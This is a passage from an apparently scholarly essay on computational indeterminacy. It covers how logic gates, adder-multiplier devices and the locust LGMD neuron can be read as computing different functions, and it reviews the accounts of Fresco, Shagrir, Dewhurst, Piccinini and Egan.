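His example is a network that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add two (2x + 2), or add one and then double (2(x + 1)). Interchange interventions can't distinguish these algorithms. Inserting the intermediate value from a run on 4 into a run on 1 gives 8 + 2 = 10 under the first and 2 × 5 = 10 under the second. Restricting the analysis to simple mappings doesn't help either, because 2x and x + 1 differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

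Morrison's suggestion is to retrain the network on new mappings and count how many parts of the algorithm would have to change.

| What the network does now | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2, to reach 4(x + ½) | 1, to reach 4(x + 1) |
| Memorises four outputs | 4 | 4 |

He trained two networks with the same structure but different starting weights, and both learned 2x + 2 equally well. He then retrained them on 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2, and on 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12. One network learned the first three faster, so by his criterion it might implement 2x + 2. The other learned the last three faster, so it might implement 2(x + 1).

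The second result is more striking, because the outputs for 4x + 4 are further from the original ones than those for 4x + 2 and so might be expected to take longer to learn. Another explanation is that the outputs for 4x + 4 are exactly twice the original ones, so a network could produce them by doubling its final weights, whatever it did before that point. Even a network that had memorised four answers could do this, although Morrison counts four changes for such a network. Comparing these networks with ones known to have memorised the answers would show how much this shortcut matters.

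The criterion also makes the algorithm depend on how the network learns. Two networks with identical weights could count as using different algorithms if their learning rules differed. Morrison accepts this consequence and argues that it is less objectionable than it seems. I think it is a good reason to treat learning speed as evidence about a network's organisation rather than as the definition of an algorithm.

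In brains, this approach could let researchers compare algorithms without first finding the right neurons. They could train animals on one rule, switch them to one of two new rules, and see which new rule the animals learn faster. But learning speed also depends on motivation, attention and other circuits. Researchers can teach different rules to copies of the same trained network, but they can't return an animal to its earlier state, so they would have to teach each new rule to different animals. Pagan's results in rats suggest that animals that perform equally well may not use the same mechanism.

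The idea gives a prediction for multiplication by logarithms. A circuit that adds log speed to a signal for size can switch from speed to the square of speed by doubling the strength of one connection, because log(θ′²) is 2 log θ′. A circuit that multiplies by speed directly would need to multiply by speed a second time. If experience can retune such a circuit, a quick change in the exponent would favour the view that it uses logarithms.

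## Whether the physical facts settle what is computed

Researchers who can set the activity of every unit in an artificial network still have to decide what that activity stands for. The same decision arises with simpler devices. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high voltage stand for "true", which makes this an AND gate, because its output is true only if both inputs are. If low voltage stands for "true" instead, the same device is an OR gate, whose output is true if at least one input is.

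| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High means true | Low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| Low | High | Low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| High | Low | Low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| High | High | High | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Further measurements won't show whether the gate computes AND or OR, because both readings fit everything it does. Fresco and colleagues, who use this example, trace the idea to the engineer Ralph Slutz, who described a similar case in about 1950. They conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which one the gate computes.

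Which output voltages follow which input voltages is still not a matter of choice, because experiments can refute a hypothesis about it. The indeterminacy is only about what the gate computes once those voltages are known.

### Grouping states and reading them

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have treated two separate problems as one. The first is *functional indeterminacy*, which concerns which physical states to group together as a single computational state, and the second is *interpretative indeterminacy*, which concerns what the states stand for.

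Their example of functional indeterminacy is a device with three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. Anyone who wants to use it as a two-valued gate must group the middle range with either the low or the high range.

| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as false | Middle counts as true |
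|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | F, F → F | F, F → F |
| Low, middle | Middle | F, F → F | F, T → T |
| Middle, middle | Middle | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| Low, high | High | F, T → T | F, T → T |
| Middle, high | High | F, T → T | T, T → T |
| High, high | Middle | T, T → F | T, T → T |

The device computes XOR if the middle range counts as false and OR if it counts as true. Swapping true and false can't turn XOR into OR, so this difference comes from how the ranges are grouped. Swapping them does turn OR into AND, so the device has both kinds of indeterminacy.

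A full description of the device would list all three voltage ranges, and both groupings follow from it. The XOR and OR readings therefore each leave out a difference between voltages that the device responds to, whereas the AND and OR readings of the original gate preserve every such difference.

The computation we attribute to a device also depends on how precisely we describe it. Another of their devices multiplies its input voltages, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. Someone who counts everything above 0.5 as true and everything else as false will call it an AND gate. The same problem arises if one researcher treats a neuron's firing rate as a graded number and another only asks whether the neuron is active.

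Devices that handle graded quantities can also be interpreted as computing different functions. For example, the same box adds if its voltages stand for numbers and multiplies if they stand for the base-2 logarithms of numbers.

| Voltages | Reading each voltage x as x | Reading each voltage x as 2ˣ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 give 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 2 and 3 give 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
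| −5 and 4 give −1 | −5 + 4 = −1 | 1/32 × 16 = 1/2 |

For centuries, engineers multiplied numbers with slide rules, which work by adding lengths. If the scale uses 25 cm for each factor of ten, the mark for 4 is 15.05 cm from the start and the mark for 8 is 22.58 cm from it. Laid end to end, these lengths reach 37.63 cm, the position of the mark for 32. If the same rule were marked in centimetres, the same movement would add 15.05 to 22.58.

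Fresco and colleagues argue that accumulating voltage is different from adding numbers, so the fact that 1 volt and 2 volts make 3 volts doesn't show that the box really only adds. A voltage stands for a number only on some scale, and the box's voltages need not be read in volts, just as the lengths on a slide rule need not be read in centimetres. Interventions of the kind used to test causal abstraction don't settle which reading is right either. Setting an input to 3 volts means setting it to 3 on one reading and to 8 on the other, and both readings predict the output correctly.

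Some limits on interpretation are necessary, though. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, every physical system computes everything. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar. The ways of reading an output need limits too. A wire that passes on whatever number it receives would "detect" primes if its users read 7 as "prime" and 8 as "not prime", but the users would be the ones working out which numbers are prime. The rival readings of the gate and the adder are harder to dismiss, because they are all simple and people have found practical uses for them.

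### Which functions escape the ambiguity

Swapping true and false doesn't always change the function. An inverter, whose output is the opposite of its input, is still an inverter after the swap. Logicians call such functions *self-dual*.

Fresco and colleagues use a standard result to work out how common self-dual functions are. A table for n true-or-false inputs has 2ⁿ rows. Swapping true and false turns each row into another, such as TTF into FFT, so the rows form pairs. A self-dual function must give opposite outputs for the two rows in a pair, so choosing one output fixes the other, which halves the number of free choices.

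| Inputs | Rows | Possible functions | Self-dual functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |

Each of the four self-dual functions of two inputs just copies or inverts one input and ignores the other. A majority vote of three inputs is also self-dual. A circuit built only from self-dual parts is self-dual, but adding one part that isn't can make the whole circuit ambiguous.

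Fresco and colleagues use these numbers to answer the suggestion that indeterminacy affects only small, uninteresting systems. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts assumed in 1943 that neurons are essentially true-or-false units. If they were right, and a typical neuron has thousands of inputs, a function picked at random for it would almost certainly be ambiguous.

But neurons don't compute functions picked at random. Suppose a neuron has five equally strong inputs and fires when at least k of them are active. Swapping true and false turns a threshold of k into a threshold of 6 − k. A neuron that needs all five inputs (AND) becomes one that needs any one (OR), and a threshold of 4 becomes a threshold of 2. Only a threshold of 3 stays the same, so one of the five possible thresholds avoids the ambiguity, compared with one in 65,536 functions picked at random.

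The numbers could also be too low. They are based on the assumption that "true" means the same physical state at the input and the output, which is natural for a gate whose inputs and output are all voltages. A neuron receives chemical transmitters and sends spikes, so it is less clear that we must read both the same way. If "true" can mean high at the input and low at the output, a wire that copies its input also counts as an inverter, and every other function likewise has more than one reading.

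The count therefore doesn't estimate how much of the brain is ambiguous. It also doesn't cast doubt on any recording, because someone who says a neuron computes AND and someone who says it computes OR can predict exactly the same spikes. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their result only for true-or-false functions.

They also deny that the noise in real brains removes the ambiguity. Noise can add to it, as Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978, because the physical facts may not determine whether a change in temperature, for example, is an input or interference. We can't settle this by asking the designer, as we could with a machine, because a brain doesn't have one.

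### The place where the locust's signals merge

Fresco and colleagues see the locust experiments as a model case of how to reduce underdetermination, because the results favoured multiplication for the LGMD as a whole. But they argue that indeterminacy remains in what they call the *merge zone*, where the signals from the neuron's dendritic fields come together. Even if we knew everything about the membrane there, we could still interpret it as either adding or multiplying.

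The experiments support less than this. The firing-rate data ruled out two sums but not log θ′ − αθ, and the evidence for the logarithmic step comes mostly from a simulation. If inhibition divides the effect of excitation, as in Keil's model, the merge zone may not add voltages. These are physical questions that more data could answer.

If the proposal is right, the merge zone adds a voltage that follows log θ′ to one that follows −αθ. Fresco and colleagues say that, on the alternative reading, the merge zone multiplies the object's speed by its size. More exactly, someone who reads both voltages as logarithms concludes that it multiplies θ′ by exp(−αθ).

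The choice of interpretation changes the algorithm as well as the function. Suppose a neuron receives two signals, 4 and 8, and treats both logarithmically.

| Stage | Voltages read as plain numbers | Voltages read as logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites | Take logarithms: 4 → 2 and 8 → 3 | Pass the numbers on: 4 → 4 and 8 → 8 |
| Merge zone | Adds: 2 + 3 = 5 | Multiplies: 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Spike initiation zone | Exponentiates: 5 → 32 | Passes the number on: 32 → 32 |

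Both columns describe the same cell with the same voltages and spikes. In one, the neuron multiplies by adding logarithms, while in the other it multiplies directly, and the dendrites and the spike initiation zone only change the physical form of the numbers. The intermediate value of 5, which looked like good evidence for the logarithmic algorithm, depends on how one reads the voltage, since the same voltage can also be read as 32.

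Recording the voltage is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a physical difference between a neuron whose voltage rises by the same amount each time the speed doubles and one whose voltage rises in proportion to speed. Researchers can also report the result without favouring either column, by saying that the voltages add and that each doubling of speed contributes the same number of millivolts. But the recording gives them no reason to take a given voltage to represent 5 rather than 32.

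### Looking upstream and downstream

Fresco and colleagues suggest choosing between readings of a stage by examining the stages before and after it. In the LGMD, the logarithmic step comes upstream of the merge zone and the exponential one downstream. These two steps make the product available to the rest of the animal, so Fresco and colleagues prefer the explanation that mentions multiplication.

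One can test the rule by leaving the merge zone alone and changing its neighbours. The inputs are again 4 and 8.

| Upstream | Merge zone | Downstream | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 + 8 = 12 | No change | 12 |
| Logarithm | 2 + 3 = 5 | Exponential | 32 |
| Logarithm | 2 + 3 = 5 | No change | 5 |
| No change | 4 + 8 = 12 | Exponential | 4,096 |

The rule works well when the output is 12, the sum, or 32, the product. When the output is 5, the logarithm of the product, the rule gives no clear answer unless we know what the next cell does with that output. The real LGMD, with its roughly cubic output curve, may be an intermediate case.

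Looking further downstream might not settle what is computed. If the locust uses only when firing peaks, any increasing output curve will work equally well. Later cells could single out the product only if they depended on how strong the signal is, not just when it peaks.

The rule also leads to a regress, because the neighbouring stages are open to reinterpretation too. The rule takes the numbers at the edges of the neuron, 4, 8 and 32, at face value, so the neuron multiplies. If they stand for their base-2 logarithms, 2, 3 and 5, the whole neuron adds. Looking at more distant stages doesn't settle which reading is right, because those stages can be reinterpreted in the same way.

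Fresco and colleagues reply that the regress stops if the neighbouring stages don't compute anything, or if the larger system computes something that stays the same on every reading, as self-dual functions do. They accept that otherwise, what the merge zone computes may be relative to what its neighbours are taken to compute.

The first two replies don't help much with the locust. Taking a logarithm is a step in the proposed algorithm, so it would be odd to say that the dendrites compute nothing. And a product doesn't stay the same on every reading, because it becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale. Some other functions of graded signals depend less on the reading. The largest of several inputs is still the largest on any scale that keeps the numbers in order, although it becomes the smallest if the scale is reversed. The middle one of three inputs stays in the middle even if the scale is reversed.

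The remaining answer is that what the merge zone computes depends on how we interpret the dendrites. The merge zone adds if the dendrites take logarithms, and multiplies if they only pass numbers on in another form. To say that the dendrites take logarithms *and* the merge zone multiplies, we would have to read the same voltage as 2 when it leaves the dendrites and as 4 when it reaches the merge zone. The rule therefore supports a claim about what the whole neuron does more than a claim about the merge zone.

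Fresco and colleagues extend their suggestion about the locust's other visual tasks to brains in general. They speculate that brains might exploit indeterminacy by connecting the same cells to different neighbours. Even if brains do reuse cells this way, it wouldn't show that the cells had been computing several functions all along, because someone who thinks a membrane only adds voltages would also expect its effect on behaviour to change with its neighbours.

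### What might make one reading correct

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of fact that might settle what a system computes. Most of them wrote about gates, but the table shows what their accounts imply for the box that adds or multiplies, both by itself and as the merge zone of a locust neuron.

| What settles the computation | Box by itself | Box in the locust neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | Adds and multiplies | Adds and multiplies |
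| Basic physical or functional structure | One mapping, which is neither a sum nor a product | The same mapping |
| Mechanism and immediate context | Unsettled | Multiplies |
| Content | Unsettled unless the voltages represent something | Depends on what the voltages represent |
| Explanatory aims | Depends on what one wants to explain | Multiplies, if that best explains how the locust detects collisions |

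David Chalmers developed the causal account partly in reply to Putnam and Searle. Papayannopoulos and colleagues explain that he requires both the states and the causal relations of a physical system to match those of the computation, including what the system would have done in other circumstances. This requirement prevents every object from computing everything, but the three-range device meets it under each of its groupings. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming.

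The main objection is that an explanation usually needs only one of the two computations. Fresco and colleagues consider the suggestion that scientists should just say a gate computes "AND or OR". That description predicts the gate's behaviour, but it is less informative than either answer alone, and a scientist satisfied with it would have no reason to investigate the neighbouring parts. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the gate computes both, and that which one to mention depends on what needs explaining. That seems reasonable, but we would still need another account of how to choose between them.

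### When two devices compute the same thing

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, avoids the choice by identifying computations without reference to logic. Suppose gate X outputs 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts, and gate Y does so if either input is. Each could serve as an AND gate in a suitable circuit. But when one input is 0 volts and the other is 5, X outputs 0 volts and Y outputs 5. Dewhurst argues that this physical difference is enough to distinguish their computations, and that "AND" and "OR" are later interpretations. On his view, the adder-multiplier performs a single computation on voltages, and whether to call it addition or multiplication is a separate question.

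Physical details always differ between systems, and Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. Fresco and colleagues point out that, on this view, an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would compute different functions, which conflicts with the usual idea that the same computation can run on different hardware.

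Dewhurst offers two possible replies. One is to let experts decide which physical properties matter, as they do when they treat two people's hearts and arteries as the same kind of system despite many small differences. The other is to accept the consequence. He also distinguishes computational from algorithmic equivalence, so two devices could follow the same procedure for adding while performing different computations in his sense.

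Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, argue that this sacrifice is unnecessary. They count two devices as equivalent if they process the same number of distinct signals, have the same number of processing units, and relate inputs to outputs in the same way. Two devices can therefore be equivalent even if the low voltage range starts at 0.10 volts in one and 0.11 in the other. One of their examples is the IBM 709 and 7090 computers, which had the same logic diagrams although the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors. Engineers couldn't just put a tube in place of a transistor, but different hardware can do the same job if the signals are suitably converted.

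Dimitri Coelho Mollo takes a similar approach. He argues that what a device computes depends on how many classes of physical states it distinguishes and how it responds to each class. The three-range device would therefore perform one three-valued computation, and neither XOR nor OR would be its basic description.

This more abstract standard allows water-driven gates to match electronic ones, but it can't distinguish between some electronic gates that behave differently. Suppose gate X outputs a low voltage unless both inputs are high, and gate Y outputs a high voltage unless both inputs are low. If A stands for low and B for high in X, and the reverse in Y, then both gates output A unless both inputs are B. Without the voltages, the two descriptions are identical, so they can't show which gate a water-driven gate matches.

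Fresco and Miłkowski can reply that the surrounding system distinguishes them. If a converter turns high pressure into high voltage, for example, the water-driven gate has a definite electronic counterpart. But then the answer depends on how the gate is connected as well as on its own structure.

### From neighbouring parts to the outside world

Gualtiero Piccinini makes this dependence explicit. He holds that a computing system is a mechanism with a purpose, and that its immediate context determines which of several possible computations it performs. For the merge zone, that context would include the dendrites and the spike initiation zone, so his account supports the view that the zone multiplies. Fresco and colleagues see their rule as compatible with this approach. However, Piccinini seems to think that context removes the indeterminacy, whereas they think that it selects one computation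 while leaving the others in place. For example, another set of neighbours could use the sum at the same time.

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that one can extend the indeterminacy to the entire system, including whatever the circuit is connected to, which leads to the same regress. He notes that some defenders of the mechanistic approach respond by looking beyond the system to its environment, as Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf did in 2025. For instance, if a circuit's purpose is to help an animal find food, the correct reading might be the one that explains its success in doing so.

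This reply makes computation depend on things outside the body, so two physically identical circuits could compute different functions in different surroundings. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the opposite position, *individualism*, the view that a system's physical structure determines what it computes, whatever its environment. The paper argues that individualists can more easily explain what it means for a system to compute incorrectly. But individualism alone doesn't settle which reading of a gate is right, so an individualist has to either accept both readings or, like Dewhurst, leave AND and OR out of the account.

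Shagrir thinks that content, meaning what the signals represent, determines what is computed. He has defended this view for more than two decades, most fully in his 2022 book *The Nature of Physical Computation*, and Mark Sprevak argued for a similar one in 2010. Shagrir's recent example is a gate that helps control a robotic arm. The gate's inputs come from the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface, and its output is high if either input is high.

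If high voltage represents pressure, the output is high when there is pressure on either side, so OR explains what the arm does. In another arm with the same gate, low voltage represents pressure. The output is then low only when there is pressure on both sides, so AND explains what that arm does.

The locust case is harder to settle by appeal to content. If the voltage follows the logarithm of the image's speed, it carries the same information about the speed as about its logarithm, because each determines the other. Saying that the voltage represents speed therefore doesn't tell us whether to read it as 2 or 4. To decide, we would need a theory of content that distinguishes a signal for "speed 4" from a signal for "log speed 2", even though the two are true of exactly the same images.

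Dewhurst raises a different problem, which he takes from Piccinini. If the computation a system performs helps determine what its states represent (their content), then it is circular to say that content also determines the computation. Shagrir's distinction between *implementation* and computation offers a way to avoid this circularity. A gate implements several abstract structures whatever its states represent, and content then determines which one it computes. Content could depend on the implemented structures and the gate's connections to the world without depending on the computation. The account still needs a theory of representation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

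### Explanation and choice

Frances Egan tries to keep the mathematics in computational theories without relying on this kind of content. In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, as Shagrir describes it, a theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes. What the system's states represent in the world, such as pressure or speed, is only a "gloss" outside the theory. The mathematical description belongs in the theory because it describes the causal organisation behind the ability that scientists want to explain. For the locust, the product would be the right description if it best explains how the animal detects collisions.

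Shagrir argues that the two robotic arms are a problem for this account, because the gate has the same causal organisation in both, yet OR explains one arm's movement and AND explains the other's. If the difference comes from what the voltages represent, then computation depends on content after all. If it comes only from scientists' interests, it is hard to see how computational structures can be as real as Egan says. Egan has answered critics who propose far-fetched interpretations by saying that such interpretations explain nothing. That answer doesn't work here, because each reading explains an arm's movement, and Shagrir says that Egan has yet to address cases like this one.

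Treating computation in the brain as a useful fiction wouldn't help. Fresco and colleagues point out that anyone who describes a circuit *as if* it computed AND still needs a reason to choose AND over OR.

Another option is to accept that computation is relative. Shagrir places André Curtis-Trudel's 2022 work on determinacy among the accounts that appeal to an explanatory perspective. On this kind of view, what a system computes is definite once someone has specified how to label its states. A gate can then be correctly described as AND or OR under different labellings, just as the same temperature can be given as 0 °C or 32 °F.

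Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, explains why many philosophers want more than a relative answer. The cognitive sciences rely on the idea that brains compute, so doubts about whether computation is objective also threaten the foundations of those sciences. But a relative answer can still be objective in an important respect. Once "true" means low voltage, the physical facts determine that the gate computes OR, whatever anyone would like it to compute, though they don't determine whether "true" *should* mean low voltage.

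Scientists may still have good reasons for preferring one description. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods that confirm physical hypotheses can also justify choosing one computational description over its rivals. For example, if one reading of the LGMD's voltage made sense of its responses to approaching objects, its responses to several objects at once, and what later cells do with its signal, that would be a better reason to adopt the reading than its success with a single approaching square. It still wouldn't refute the alternative if each description could be translated exactly into the other, as 2 + 3 = 5 can be translated into 4 × 8 = 32.
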